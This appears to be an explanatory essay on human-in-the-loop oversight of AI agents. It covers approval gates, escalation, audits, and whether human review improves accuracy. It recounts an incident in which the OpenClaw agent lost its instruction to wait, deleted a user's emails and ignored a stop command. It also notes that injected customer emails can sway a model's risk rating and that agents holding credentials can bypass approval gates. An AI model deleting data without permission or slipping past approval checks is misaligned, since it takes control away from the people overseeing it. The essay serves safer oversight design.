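# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI systems: its purposes, patterns and costs

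## What it means to have a human in the loop

In human-in-the-loop oversight, an AI system's work has no effect until a person acts on it. A radiologist checks a scan that a program has marked as suspicious before reporting a finding. A finance clerk approves a payment that software has prepared. A programmer approves or rejects a coding assistant's request to delete a file. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, and many companies build a human step into their products whether or not the law requires it. They hope this step will catch errors, increase customers' trust in the result and satisfy regulators.

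The phrase "human in the loop" is older than today's AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three lineages. In aviation, the human in the loop is an operator who must keep automation from doing unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, it is someone who authorises a consequential action, especially an attack. By 2012 Human Rights Watch was sorting weapons by whether a human must start the action, can abort it, or has no part in it. In machine learning, it is a person whose feedback or labels improve the model. All three meanings now apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as email, databases or a command line. A user who approves an agent's next step is guarding against harm, authorising an action and possibly producing training data.

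Mitchell and colleagues define "human in the loop" broadly, to cover people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. That definition suits a history of the idea, but a narrower one works better for determining whether a particular decision had a human check.

### Where the person stands

The loop is the path from the input an AI system receives to an effect in the world. A human is *in the loop* if the effect cannot happen until a person has acted on that case. For example, an online shop might use an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, compares both with the shop's refund policy, and sends an instruction to pay or refuse. A human would be in the loop if a clerk had to press a button before any decision went out.

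If the agent instead pays by itself while the clerk watches the payments on a screen and can halt them, she is *on the loop*. A manager who writes the refund policy and looks at weekly totals, but never at individual requests, is *over the loop*. If nobody does any of these things, humans are *out of the loop*.

You can tell the first two apart by what happens when the person does nothing. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a documentation page for programmers building agents on the company's platform, includes sample code for an expense claim that waits up to seven days for approval and stops with an error if nobody answers. The approver is in the loop. If the code let the claim go through when the time ran out, the approver would only be on the loop, even with the same screen and button.

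Other writers define these terms differently, and "over the loop" is the least settled of them. Its nearest equivalent in *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) is "human-in-command", which gives people ultimate authority over a system. But the paper's example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial. If the predictions have no effect until she does so, she is in the loop by the definition above. The paper's example of a human on the loop is also mixed. Software processes non-serious adverse events from clinical trials by itself and flags the ones it cannot handle. A flagged report has to wait for a person, so someone is in the loop for that report. Sending such a case to a person is known as escalation. It therefore makes more sense to apply these terms to a case than to a whole product.

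It also matters where the path begins. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) illustrate this with a lift in *Humans in the Loop*. If the lift's task is to travel to whatever floor somebody requests, it has had no human in the loop since lift operators disappeared, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop. For present purposes, the path starts at the system's input, which is the passenger's button press or the customer's email. The passenger and the customer are therefore not reviewers, meaning people who check, approve, correct or stop the system's work.

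People who label training data drop out for a similar reason. Someone who once marked thousands of old emails as "valid claim" or "fraud" may have shaped the agent's decisions more than the clerk ever will. But her work was over before today's request arrived. The request does not wait for her, and she cannot stop it. (The clerk's own approvals may later serve as training data too, but what makes her a reviewer is her hold over the case in front of her.)

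Crootof and colleagues adopt a narrow definition like this themselves, but they call it misleading because it leaves out everyone else who shapes an automated decision: the people who design the system, choose its data, buy it, or decide which question it answers. Lawmakers who overlook these people will tend to regulate only the person in the loop.

### Review as one part of oversight

Checking single cases is one part of human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that these people have been assigned and trained, so a colleague who happens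 to notice an odd refund is not doing oversight. Oversight succeeds to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which a count of reviewed cases does not measure.

They divide oversight into at least three layers. *Real-time* oversight halts, changes or overrides single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. *Systemic* oversight examines many cases and recalibrates, retrains or redesigns the system, as when a developer notices that a model's performance has drifted. *Compliance* oversight enforces regulatory and contractual duties, as when patient reports lead a hospital officer to order retraining. People in the loop and people on the loop both work in the real-time layer, but they can pass problems they cannot fix to another layer. In the shop, the clerk might tell the engineers about a kind of receipt that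 the agent keeps misreading.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three degrees of effectiveness, each more demanding than the last. In *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. *Error detection* requires the person to find inadequate outputs, which may look normal, and decide whether to override them. *Synergy* requires the person to correct the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, so that person and machine together do better than either would alone. A clerk who rejects anything slightly unusual could do very well at error detection but fail at synergy. She would have a high catch rate (the share of the agent's errors that she notices and corrects) but also many false overrides (correct outputs that she wrongly blocks).

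### What a reviewer needs in order to matter

In practice, the shop's clerk needs five things to oversee the agent. She needs *information*: the customer's message, the order record, and some indication of why the agent decided as it did. She needs the *competence* to apply the refund policy. She also needs *time*, since one clerk reviewing all 500 requests in an eight-hour day would have a little under a minute for each. She needs the *authority* to refuse a refund without asking permission. Finally, she needs a *working means of intervention*, so that pressing "reject" stops the payment.

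Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the most careful philosophical account of why such things matter. They start from the view that the main objective of oversight is to mitigate risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- *Causal power*: she can establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world.
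- *Epistemic access*: she has sufficient knowledge of her situation, including what the system is doing and what her interventions would bring about.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on any available course of action and follow through with it.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to do what the role is for.

Authority and a working button fall under causal power, and information falls under epistemic access. Competence mostly helps a person gain and keep that access, so Sterz and colleagues leave it out of the definition, although they doubt that anyone could be effective without it. Lack of time reduces epistemic access and, if the person has only a split second to object, causal power too.

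A practical checklist tends to miss the last two conditions. An exhausted clerk may have the information, authority and controls she needs to intervene, but still be unable to concentrate. A clerk who earns a bonus for every closed case has a reason not to check carefully. Designers have limited influence over motives, though *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could make the right motives more likely.

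On this account, the first three conditions are also exactly what makes a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. An overseer without causal power is neither effective nor to blame, whatever her job title. The account is weakest in its use of the word "sufficient", which Sterz and colleagues leave vague on purpose because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different kinds of control. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. That seems right, but it means the shop can use the theory to decide what to check but not how much of it would be enough.

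### Three awkward cases

If the clerk approves all 500 refunds without reading one, she is still in the loop, because no refund is paid until she approves it. Crootof and colleagues deliberately define the term to include anyone involved in a particular decision, effective or not, because the law so often puts people in that position. Other scholars, including Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, count a person as in the loop only if they have some degree of meaningful influence. The broader definition is useful because it lets us say that a loop exists but does nothing. Review that exists on paper but has no real chance of changing the outcome is nominal review, or rubber-stamping. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, this clerk has causal power, since she could refuse a refund, but no epistemic access, and whether that is her fault depends on whether she had time to read the requests.

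A supervisor who has a stop button but is not watching is on the loop according to his job description, but he might as well be out of it for any refund that goes out while his attention is elsewhere. Sterz and colleagues discuss a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, work so dull that a normal person cannot help drifting off, and they count this as a failure of self-control. A supervisor who watches closely but whose button does not work has what they call a pseudo-option, meaning that he only seems able to influence the system. The two problems need different remedies, since training cannot make up for a broken button and the bored supervisor already has one that works. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly notes that failures in these set-ups are often outside the human's control, and warns against making the human a scapegoat.

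The last case is an auditor who samples last week's refunds. However attentive she is, she is over the loop rather than in it, because the money has already moved. Her work falls in the systemic layer if she is looking for faults in the agent, or the compliance layer if she is looking for breaches of a rule. Her causal power is mostly over next week's refunds. If the shop can reverse a payment, she also has some over last week's, which makes auditing a better substitute for prior review with refunds than with deleted records or surgery.

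### What the person is there to do

Cloudflare's product manual lists four purposes: compliance, because regulations may require human approval for certain actions; safety, because high-stakes operations such as payments and deletions need oversight; quality, because human review catches errors that the AI might miss; and trust, because users feel more confident when they can approve critical actions. The manual offers no evidence for these reasons, but they are a fair sample of what vendors say. Safety and quality both depend on a reviewer who catches wrong outputs before they take effect, so the two can reasonably be combined as accuracy, alongside trust and compliance.

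These are three different things, and a shop can have some without the others. Suppose the clerk who approves decisions without reading them tells each customer, truthfully, that a person approved the decision. Customers may well feel reassured, and the shop's complete log of approvals would satisfy a rule that requires only a human sign-off (many laws require more), but all of the agent's errors go through. Or suppose the shop removes the clerk and gives the money to the auditor, whose findings lead to a better agent. Errors may fall, but customers see no human involved and the shop doesn't meet the sign-off rule.

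Involving a person in a decision does not guarantee that it will be accurate. Crootof and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved. A later audit found that 93% of these determinations were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer had taken part. The two groups of cases may have differed, so human review may not fully explain the lower error rate, but nearly half of the accusations that passed a reviewer were still false. After a class action, the state promised to involve a human in every fraud determination, a procedural commitment that guarantees no particular error rate.

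There are reasons to have a human in the loop besides accuracy, trust and compliance. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles that a lawmaker might want the human to play, and they do not claim that the list is complete.

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, adapt a result to unusual circumstances, or counter bias |
| Resilience | Act as a backstop, or stop the system in an emergency |
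| Justificatory | Give reasons, so that the decision seems legitimate |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people whom the decision affects |
| Accountability | Carry liability or blame |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that somebody has done something about the risk |
| Friction | Slow the system down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system |

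One person can fill several of these roles at once, and some roles require very little effort. A clerk who approves everything without reading it still serves as a stand-in and a warm body, and adds some friction.

What a reviewer needs therefore depends on the aim. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that, in a study involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link to the crash than those who had one. The paper advises designers to put knowledge and causal influence first where the goal is to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes, and says these may matter less where the goal is only better performance. The second claim deserves some caution because it is inferred from how people felt about responsibility, not from measured performance.

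Sterz and colleagues see no inherent conflict between mitigating risk and improving accuracy, trust or accountability, and a clerk who met all four of their conditions would probably help with most of these aims. But a measure that serves one aim can damage another. They point out that having to justify their decisions may make overseers more attentive, but that people who must file a report each time they override the system may let an output stand if they doubt they could explain themselves well. If the shop required such reports, its records would improve, but some refunds that the clerk thought were wrong would go out anyway.

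## The main patterns of human review, step by step

Suppose the online shop's agent gets two of today's 500 refund requests wrong. One customer paid $94.00 for a lamp that arrived broken, and the agent prepares a refund of $940.00. Another customer has a valid claim, but the agent misreads the date on his receipt and prepares a refusal. The shop can involve a person in at least seven ways, and few of them would reliably catch both mistakes.

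Published lists of patterns are usually shorter. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, names three common ones: approval before an action, review after it, and escalation when software detects a risk. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found at least four kinds of oversight work: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, watching it in real time, and reviewing its work afterwards. Neither list includes a second reader who works separately from the machine.

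| Pattern | When the person acts | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss | Cases it delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | After the agent proposes an action, before it runs | Those visible in the proposed action, such as a wrong amount | Those in actions without a gate, or in facts missing from the screen | Every case that reaches the gate |
| Escalation | When a case matches a trigger, such as low confidence | Those in cases that look difficult | Those in cases that look easy | Some |
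| Machine draft with human editing | After the agent writes a draft, before anyone sends it | Wrong facts, amounts and wording | Whatever the draft leaves out | Every case |
| Independent second reader | Alongside the agent, without seeing its answer | Those that only one of the two makes | Those that both make | Every case |
| Live monitoring with a stop control | While the agent works | Visible runs of odd behaviour | Single errors that look normal, and anything too fast to stop | None, unless the person steps in |
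| Sampled audit | After the action | Faults that recur | Most one-off errors | None |
| Standing rules | Before any case arrives | Those that somebody foresaw | Those that nobody foresaw | None, unless a rule sends the case to a person |

### What happens to the two mistakes

An approval gate stops the agent before an action and waits for a person to approve or reject it. How much it catches depends on which actions it covers. If the shop puts a gate on payments only, the clerk sees the $940 refund, but the mistaken refusal is sent without review because it involves no payment.

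With escalation, the agent settles most requests and sends the rest to the clerk. AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* describes a service from Amazon's cloud-computing business that can send a scanned form to a person when the model reading it has low confidence in its result. (AWS closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026, though existing ones can still use it.) With this arrangement, the clerk would see the mistaken refusal only if the agent had low confidence in the receipt date. Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira*, a guide to the company's work-tracking software, advises against relying on an agent to judge its own confidence and recommends that people define the triggers themselves, such as missing information or a change above a set size.

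When the agent only drafts, the clerk corrects its reply and the amount, then sends both herself. She can fix a wrong figure or a clumsy sentence, which a plain yes or no doesn't allow. But she starts from the agent's answer. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring that found people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. If the draft opens with an apology for the customer's out-of-date receipt, the clerk has little reason to look at the receipt.

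An independent second reader avoids that problem. The clerk decides on the request without seeing the agent's answer, software compares the two decisions, and any disagreement goes to a supervisor. Because the clerk reads the receipt date herself, she would probably catch the mistaken refusal, and her $94 wouldn't match the agent's $940. If she and the agent make the same error, such as accepting a convincing forged receipt, it still gets through. The shop also has to pay someone to read all 500 requests in full.

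Live monitoring puts the clerk on the loop. She might notice forty refunds going to the same card in ten minutes. She would probably miss the mistaken refusal, which looks like any other, and the money may be gone by the time she reads "$940.00". Mitchell and colleagues accept that real-time monitoring can help people catch mistakes early, but agents often produce steps faster than anyone can review them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by the AI developer Anthropic suggesting that experienced users more often let agents act without asking, but also interrupt them more often. Some people therefore seem to shift from approving actions to monitoring them as they gain experience, though that doesn't mean they interrupt the right ones.

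A sampled audit covers a share of the completed cases. The Amazon service supports this too. AWS's *Use Human Loop Activation Conditions JSON Schema with Amazon Rekognition* explains that the developer enters a percentage and the service sends that share of the model's outputs to people. If the shop audited a random 5% of its requests, or 25 a day, a single mistake would have a 1-in-20 chance of being sampled. A fault that affected 20 requests a day would have about a 65% chance of appearing in the first day's sample and a better than 99% chance within five days, though the auditor would still have to recognise it. Auditing therefore works well for finding a type of receipt that the agent keeps misreading, but poorly for stopping a single $940 refund.

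With standing rules, the person decides before any requests arrive. A manager might let the agent refund up to $50 without asking, and forbid any refund larger than the customer's payment. The ban would block the $940 refund without involving a reviewer. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a page of guidance for developers, calls standing permissions "persistent trust grants". A reviewer approves a pattern of operation once, and the agent can then carry out matching operations without asking again. AWS advises developers to tie each grant to a specific command, form of argument or resource, to make it revocable, and never to approve all future operations of a type.

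Some toolkits also offer looser permissions. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes an option that lets a reviewer approve a tool for the rest of an agent's run. A clerk who chose this option for a $20 refund would also be approving every later refund in that run, even one for $940.

### An approval gate from proposal to payment

The approval gate is the most complex of these patterns, and several companies now build one into their agent toolkits. Their documentation is evidence of what developers can build, but not of how many errors reviewers catch when using a gate.

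To pay someone, a language model has to produce a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, and ordinary software carries it out. For the broken lamp, the call might name a refund tool, an order number and an amount of $940.00. The gate sits between the call and its execution. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* documents a toolkit in which the agent pauses before a call that needs approval can run. The developer's application then receives the pending request and a saved state from which the same run can continue.

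Code outside the model has to decide which calls need approval. *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools*, from the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit, includes sample code that asks for confirmation when a reimbursement exceeds 1,000. The $940 refund would not require confirmation under that rule. A better rule would compare the refund with the price of the order.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate with three stages. Deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules let low-risk ones through, and a person reviews the rest. In the shop, a deny rule could stop any refund larger than the order. The clerk could then spend her time on questions that code can't settle, such as whether a photo shows the damage the customer describes.

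AWS warns against leaving this sorting to a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the request. A customer could write an email that leads the model to rate a fraudulent claim as low-risk. AWS accepts a model's rating as an extra input if fixed rules check it again.

Suppose the shop has no such deny rule and sends every payment to the clerk. She may be at lunch, so the system has to save its state until she responds. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes storing the complete call, with its arguments and a risk assessment, so that the call that eventually runs is the one the agent proposed. The agent can handle other requests while the lamp refund waits.

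Resuming after a pause can repeat actions that were already completed. LangGraph, an agent framework from the company LangChain, also saves the state, but on resuming it restarts the whole block of code that contained the pause. If the shop's code emailed the customer and then paused for approval, she would get the email twice. LangChain therefore tells developers to place actions with outside effects after the pause, or to make them safe to repeat. Cloudflare's system for running model-written code also reruns the code, but it takes the results of completed calls from a log instead of making those calls again.

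The clerk's screen should show her the action itself. Holloran (2026), a software developer, recommends in his blog post *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* that reviewers see the tool's name, its actual arguments, and the effect as calculated by ordinary code. In his example, the screen reads "Refund $940.00 of $94.00", and a reviewer can see at once that this is wrong. The model's explanation, that it is refunding the customer because the lamp arrived broken, would be true but would hide the error.

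AWS wants reviewers to have more context, including the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. This fits Holloran's advice if the clerk uses the reasoning to decide where to look and doesn't treat it as evidence. She also needs the sources, because a line that reads "Refuse: receipt too old" looks fine, and she can catch the mistaken refusal only if the receipt is on the screen too.

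LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* lists four answers the clerk can then give. She can approve the call as it stands, edit the amount to $94.00, or reject the call and give the agent a reason. She can also "respond", which is meant for tools for asking a person a question, and her message then replaces the tool's result. Responding would be a bad way to refuse a refund, because the agent would treat her message as a successful result and might tell the customer that the money was on its way.

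If she edits the amount, the software by default sends the model a message that a reviewer replaced the call and an instruction not to issue the original again. LangChain advises keeping edits small, since large changes may lead the model to call the tool several times or act unexpectedly.

Once the clerk has settled on $94.00, the system should pay that customer that amount exactly once. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that a log entry reading "Alice approved" doesn't ensure this, because it doesn't identify what Alice approved or which version of the policy applied. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes a system called EffectMatch, which turns an approval into a signed permission for one specific outcome. The software marks the permission as used before it starts the payment, so an automatic retry can't pay the customer again. Holloran suggests the simpler safeguard of recording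 each tool call's ID and refusing to run the same call twice.

The system should also check the approver's authority. In one version of Google's reimbursement example, the code reports that a manager has approved a large payment as soon as a confirmation arrives, without checking who sent it. This is sample code for an experimental feature, but a shop that copied it could let a junior clerk approve refunds she isn't allowed to issue herself. Holloran also warns about this problem.

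Finally, the software logs what happened. AWS recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision, any escalation, and the times of the request and the answer. Those times could later show that a reviewer answers every request within two seconds.

### When nobody answers, or circumstances change

LangGraph waits indefinitely for an answer, so developers have to decide what should happen if nobody responds. Cloudflare's sample code sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24. AWS recommends a safe fallback when time runs out, typically blocking the operation, and OpenAI gives similar advice for cybersecurity work.

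Blocking an unanswered request is a sensible default for a deletion but less neutral for a refund, because the customer can't tell a blocked refund from a refusal. The shop would do better to pass the refund request to another clerk than to close it.

An approval can also be out of date by the time the software acts on it. The clerk might approve the lamp refund the next morning, after a colleague has already refunded the customer by phone. *Beyond Approved Actions* gives a similar example, in which someone approves paying an invoice and the vendor is then blocked. Under the paper's design, a change in the target, the amount or the relevant circumstances cancels the approval. LangChain's less formal advice is to look up prices, stock and policy again after a long pause, and to confirm that permission still holds, before acting. The shop's software should therefore check the order again just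 before it pays, and return the request to the clerk if anything relevant has changed.

Changing the approval rule while a request is pending can also cause failures. LangChain's software applies the rule again when the agent resumes. If the rule no longer requires approval, the tool runs and the software ignores the reviewer's decision, even a rejection. For example, the shop might require approval for refunds over $50, and the manager might raise the limit to $100 while a $75 refund is waiting. If the clerk then rejects the refund, the shop still pays it when the agent resumes. LangChain tells developers that the rule must always give the same result for the same call, which rules out a limit that someone can change while requests are pending.

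### Why the gate has to be software

Telling the agent to ask before it pays would be simpler. Summer Yue tried something like this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, in The Daily Star, identifies her as Director of Alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In messages that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, she says she asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to.

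This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more, and her instruction disappeared. The agent began deleting her emails. She typed "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone, but it had no effect, and she had to run to her computer to halt the agent.

This is one person's account of one incident, but the incident didn't require an attacker or an unusual request. An instruction is only text for the model to process, so it can drop out of the conversation, and a customer's email can contradict it. Holloran therefore recommends putting the policy in code that runs after the model makes a tool call. If OpenClaw's deletion tool had required approval in code, it would have waited for Yue whether or not her instruction was still in the conversation. The stop control in live monitoring likewise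 needs to cut off the agent's tools instead of sending the model another message.

A software gate can still fail if the agent has a way around it. *Guarded Commits* describes this problem in code changes. The person who approved a change typically used to hold the login credential that authorised it. Now the agent's process may hold the credential while the person reviews the change somewhere else, so nothing forces the change to wait for approval. Likewise, a gate on the refund agent's refund tool protects very little if the agent has the password to the shop's payment account. The paper proposes confining the credential to a component that acts only when a valid approval is on record.

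### Where the gate goes

Pan's *Where to Put the Human* also uses a refund to explain where a gate belongs. In his example, the agent looks up the customer, verifies the order history, calculates the amount, issues the refund, sends a confirmation email and updates the customer's record. Pan puts the gate immediately before the refund. If the clerk reviewed the case just before the email instead, the $940 would already have been paid and she would be approving only the email.

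A gate can also come too early. Some agents show the user a plan before they start, and *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists this among the most practical ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. But a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later step, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes. In the lamp example, the plan to check the order, refund the customer and send an email looks fine, because the $940 doesn't appear until the agent calculates the refund.

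Pan would let everything after the refund run without further approval. That seems reasonable for a standard confirmation email, but less so if the agent writes each message itself, because it might include another customer's details and nobody can take back a sent email. AWS puts external communications in the same higher-risk group as financial transactions and deletions.

The mistaken refusal takes effect when the email is sent and never reaches the refund step, so the shop also needs a gate before refusals, or at least an audit that includes them.

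Review at the end of a chain works well enough if nothing in the chain has taken effect yet. Atlassian describes a coding agent that submits its work as a draft pull request, a proposed change that people examine before it joins the main code. Even if the agent has taken fifty steps, the reviewer can still discard the change. The shop could similarly hold each day's payments until the evening so that the clerk could review them before any money moved, but every customer would have to wait.

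## Whether human review makes decisions more accurate

The claim that human review makes decisions more accurate rests on four premises, wherever in the process the review takes place. These are that (1) the AI system makes errors, (2) the reviewer notices some of them, (3) they replace those with the right decision, and (4) they correct more wrong decisions than they introduce. The last premise is the easiest to forget, but Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases.

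The second premise can also be true when the third is false. A clerk who sees that $940 is wrong might type $49 instead of $94, and the customer would still get the wrong refund. Such a case doesn't count towards her catch rate.

### When a reviewer helps

Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *c* the clerk's catch rate and *f* her false override rate, meaning the share of correct decisions that she wrongly changes or blocks. Some of the agent's errors get past her, which contributes *e*(1 − *c*). She also adds errors to cases that the agent got right, which contributes (1 − *e*)*f*. So:

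error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review helps if this is lower than *e*. That happens when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, or in words, when she rescues more decisions than she spoils. Rearranging gives the break-even point:

review helps only if *e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*)

Suppose that the clerk catches 60% of the agent's errors and wrongly changes 2% of its correct decisions. (Both figures are invented.) The break-even error rate is 0.02 / 0.62, or about 3.2%. With 500 refund requests a day, the averages come out like this:

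| Agent's error rate | Errors before review | Errors she corrects | Correct decisions she spoils | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 15 | 9.5 | 19.5 (3.9%) |
| 2% | 10 | 6 | 9.8 | 13.8 (2.76%) |
| 0.4% | 2 | 1.2 | 10.0 | 10.8 (2.2%) |

The same clerk, working equally well, makes the first agent's decisions more accurate and the second agent's less accurate. The bottom row shows the day of the lamp refund and the misread receipt, when the agent made only two mistakes. To avoid lowering accuracy that day, she would have to wrongly change fewer than about one in 415 of the correct decisions.

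The formula treats *c* and *f* as fixed, but they probably change with the agent. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that as AI systems become more accurate, their remaining errors become rarer, and human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. The clerk may also lose attention over a long run of approvals. If her catch rate fell to 30% while her false override rate stayed at 2%, the break-even point would rise to about 6.3%. But a clerk who has learned to trust the agent may also overrule it less when it is right. If *f* fell to 0.5% at the same time, break-even would be about 1.6%, and review would again help an agent with a 2% error rate. The shop can't tell which is happening from the agent's accuracy alone, so somebody has to recheck a sample of what the clerk approved and a sample of what she changed.

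Counting errors also treats them all as equally costly. With the 2% agent, the clerk corrects 6 errors and adds 9.8. Suppose the agent's errors resemble the lamp refund, which overpays by $846, and each false override costs the shop $50 in complaints and staff time. Leaving aside the clerk's wages in this example and the next, review prevents about $5,080 of losses and causes $490, so it is well worth having even though it raises the error rate. Review can also lose the shop money while making its decisions more accurate. Suppose the 5% agent's errors are mostly overpayments of $10, and a false override still costs $50. The clerk's 15 corrections then save $150, but her 9.5 new errors cost $475.

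Suppose a system gets a fraction *e* of decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of those errors but wrongly overrides a fraction *f* of the correct decisions. Review reduces losses if *ec* times the loss from an uncorrected error exceeds (1 − *e*)*f* times the loss from a false override. This supports reviewing large payments, but not every decision.

All else equal, the formula implies that review is most useful where the system is weakest. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI-assisted social science. It tested HLER, a workflow that stops research projects at set points for human review, and found far fewer critical failures than when the model ran unconstrained. A substantial share of projects still had designs that couldn't support a causal claim. HLER also constrains the model in other ways, so the improvement can't all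 be attributed to human review.

### What experiments find on average

The best-known evidence predates most of today's systems. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is close to what the shop's clerk does.

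The human-AI combinations did better than people alone but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In that second comparison, the combinations' average score was lower by about a quarter of the standard deviation of individual scores (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The combination showed a loss (−0.27) when participants chose from a fixed set of options and a gain (+0.19) when they created open-ended content such as text or images. The gain was based on only 34 results and was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two types of task was significant. Paying or refusing a refund is a decision and writing to the customer about it is creation, so the clerk may add more by editing the agent's emails than by approving or rejecting its refunds.

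The shop needs to compare review with the agent alone. The overall average is slightly less suited to that, because a combination that falls short of an excellent clerk might still beat a mediocre agent. The breakdown by relative ability is more useful. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (+0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54).

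One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves, which is consistent with both results.

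The meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes, which gave some reason to hope that the problem was going away. Its successor, reported by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, is less encouraging. It covered only generative AI and drew on 420 papers, almost all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the combination again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18).

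The loss has persisted with newer systems, but the exact figures should be read with some caution. AI agents did the search, screening and data extraction for this second analysis, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. The studies also differ too much for any average to predict how a particular clerk will do.

### Where doctors lose the model's accuracy

Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested whether access to a language model improved physicians' reasoning about written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the scores of physicians with and without access differed by two percentage points, which was not statistically significant, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians using conventional resources.

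*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reused those cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its assessment with the doctor's and comment on both. This time doctors improved clearly, and their scores did not differ significantly from the model's own. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used the newer GPT-5 and harder cases involving kidney disease, and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

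| Trial | Participants | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 | 75% | 85% if the model went first, 82% if the doctor did | 87% or 90% (the paper gives both) |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 97 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The first two trials scored the quality of reasoning and the third scored diagnoses, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

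In the kidney trial, doctors gave their own answer before they saw GPT-5's. In 178 cases, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Doctors switched to a correct answer in 85 of these cases and stayed wrong in the other 93. If GPT-5 is the system and the doctor is its reviewer, those 93 are false overrides. Much of the 20-point gap between the assisted doctors and the model therefore came from doctors rejecting good advice, a failure of the fourth premise.

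The trial also found that only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. This probably understates how often a wrong suggestion changes a doctor's mind, because the 69 appear to be all of the initially correct answers, including any that GPT-5 agreed with.

### When the system's answer is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Anchoring is a related problem in which a person's judgment shifts toward an answer she saw before forming her own. Both reduce the share of errors that reviewers catch. To measure these effects, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong, so they often plant the errors themselves.

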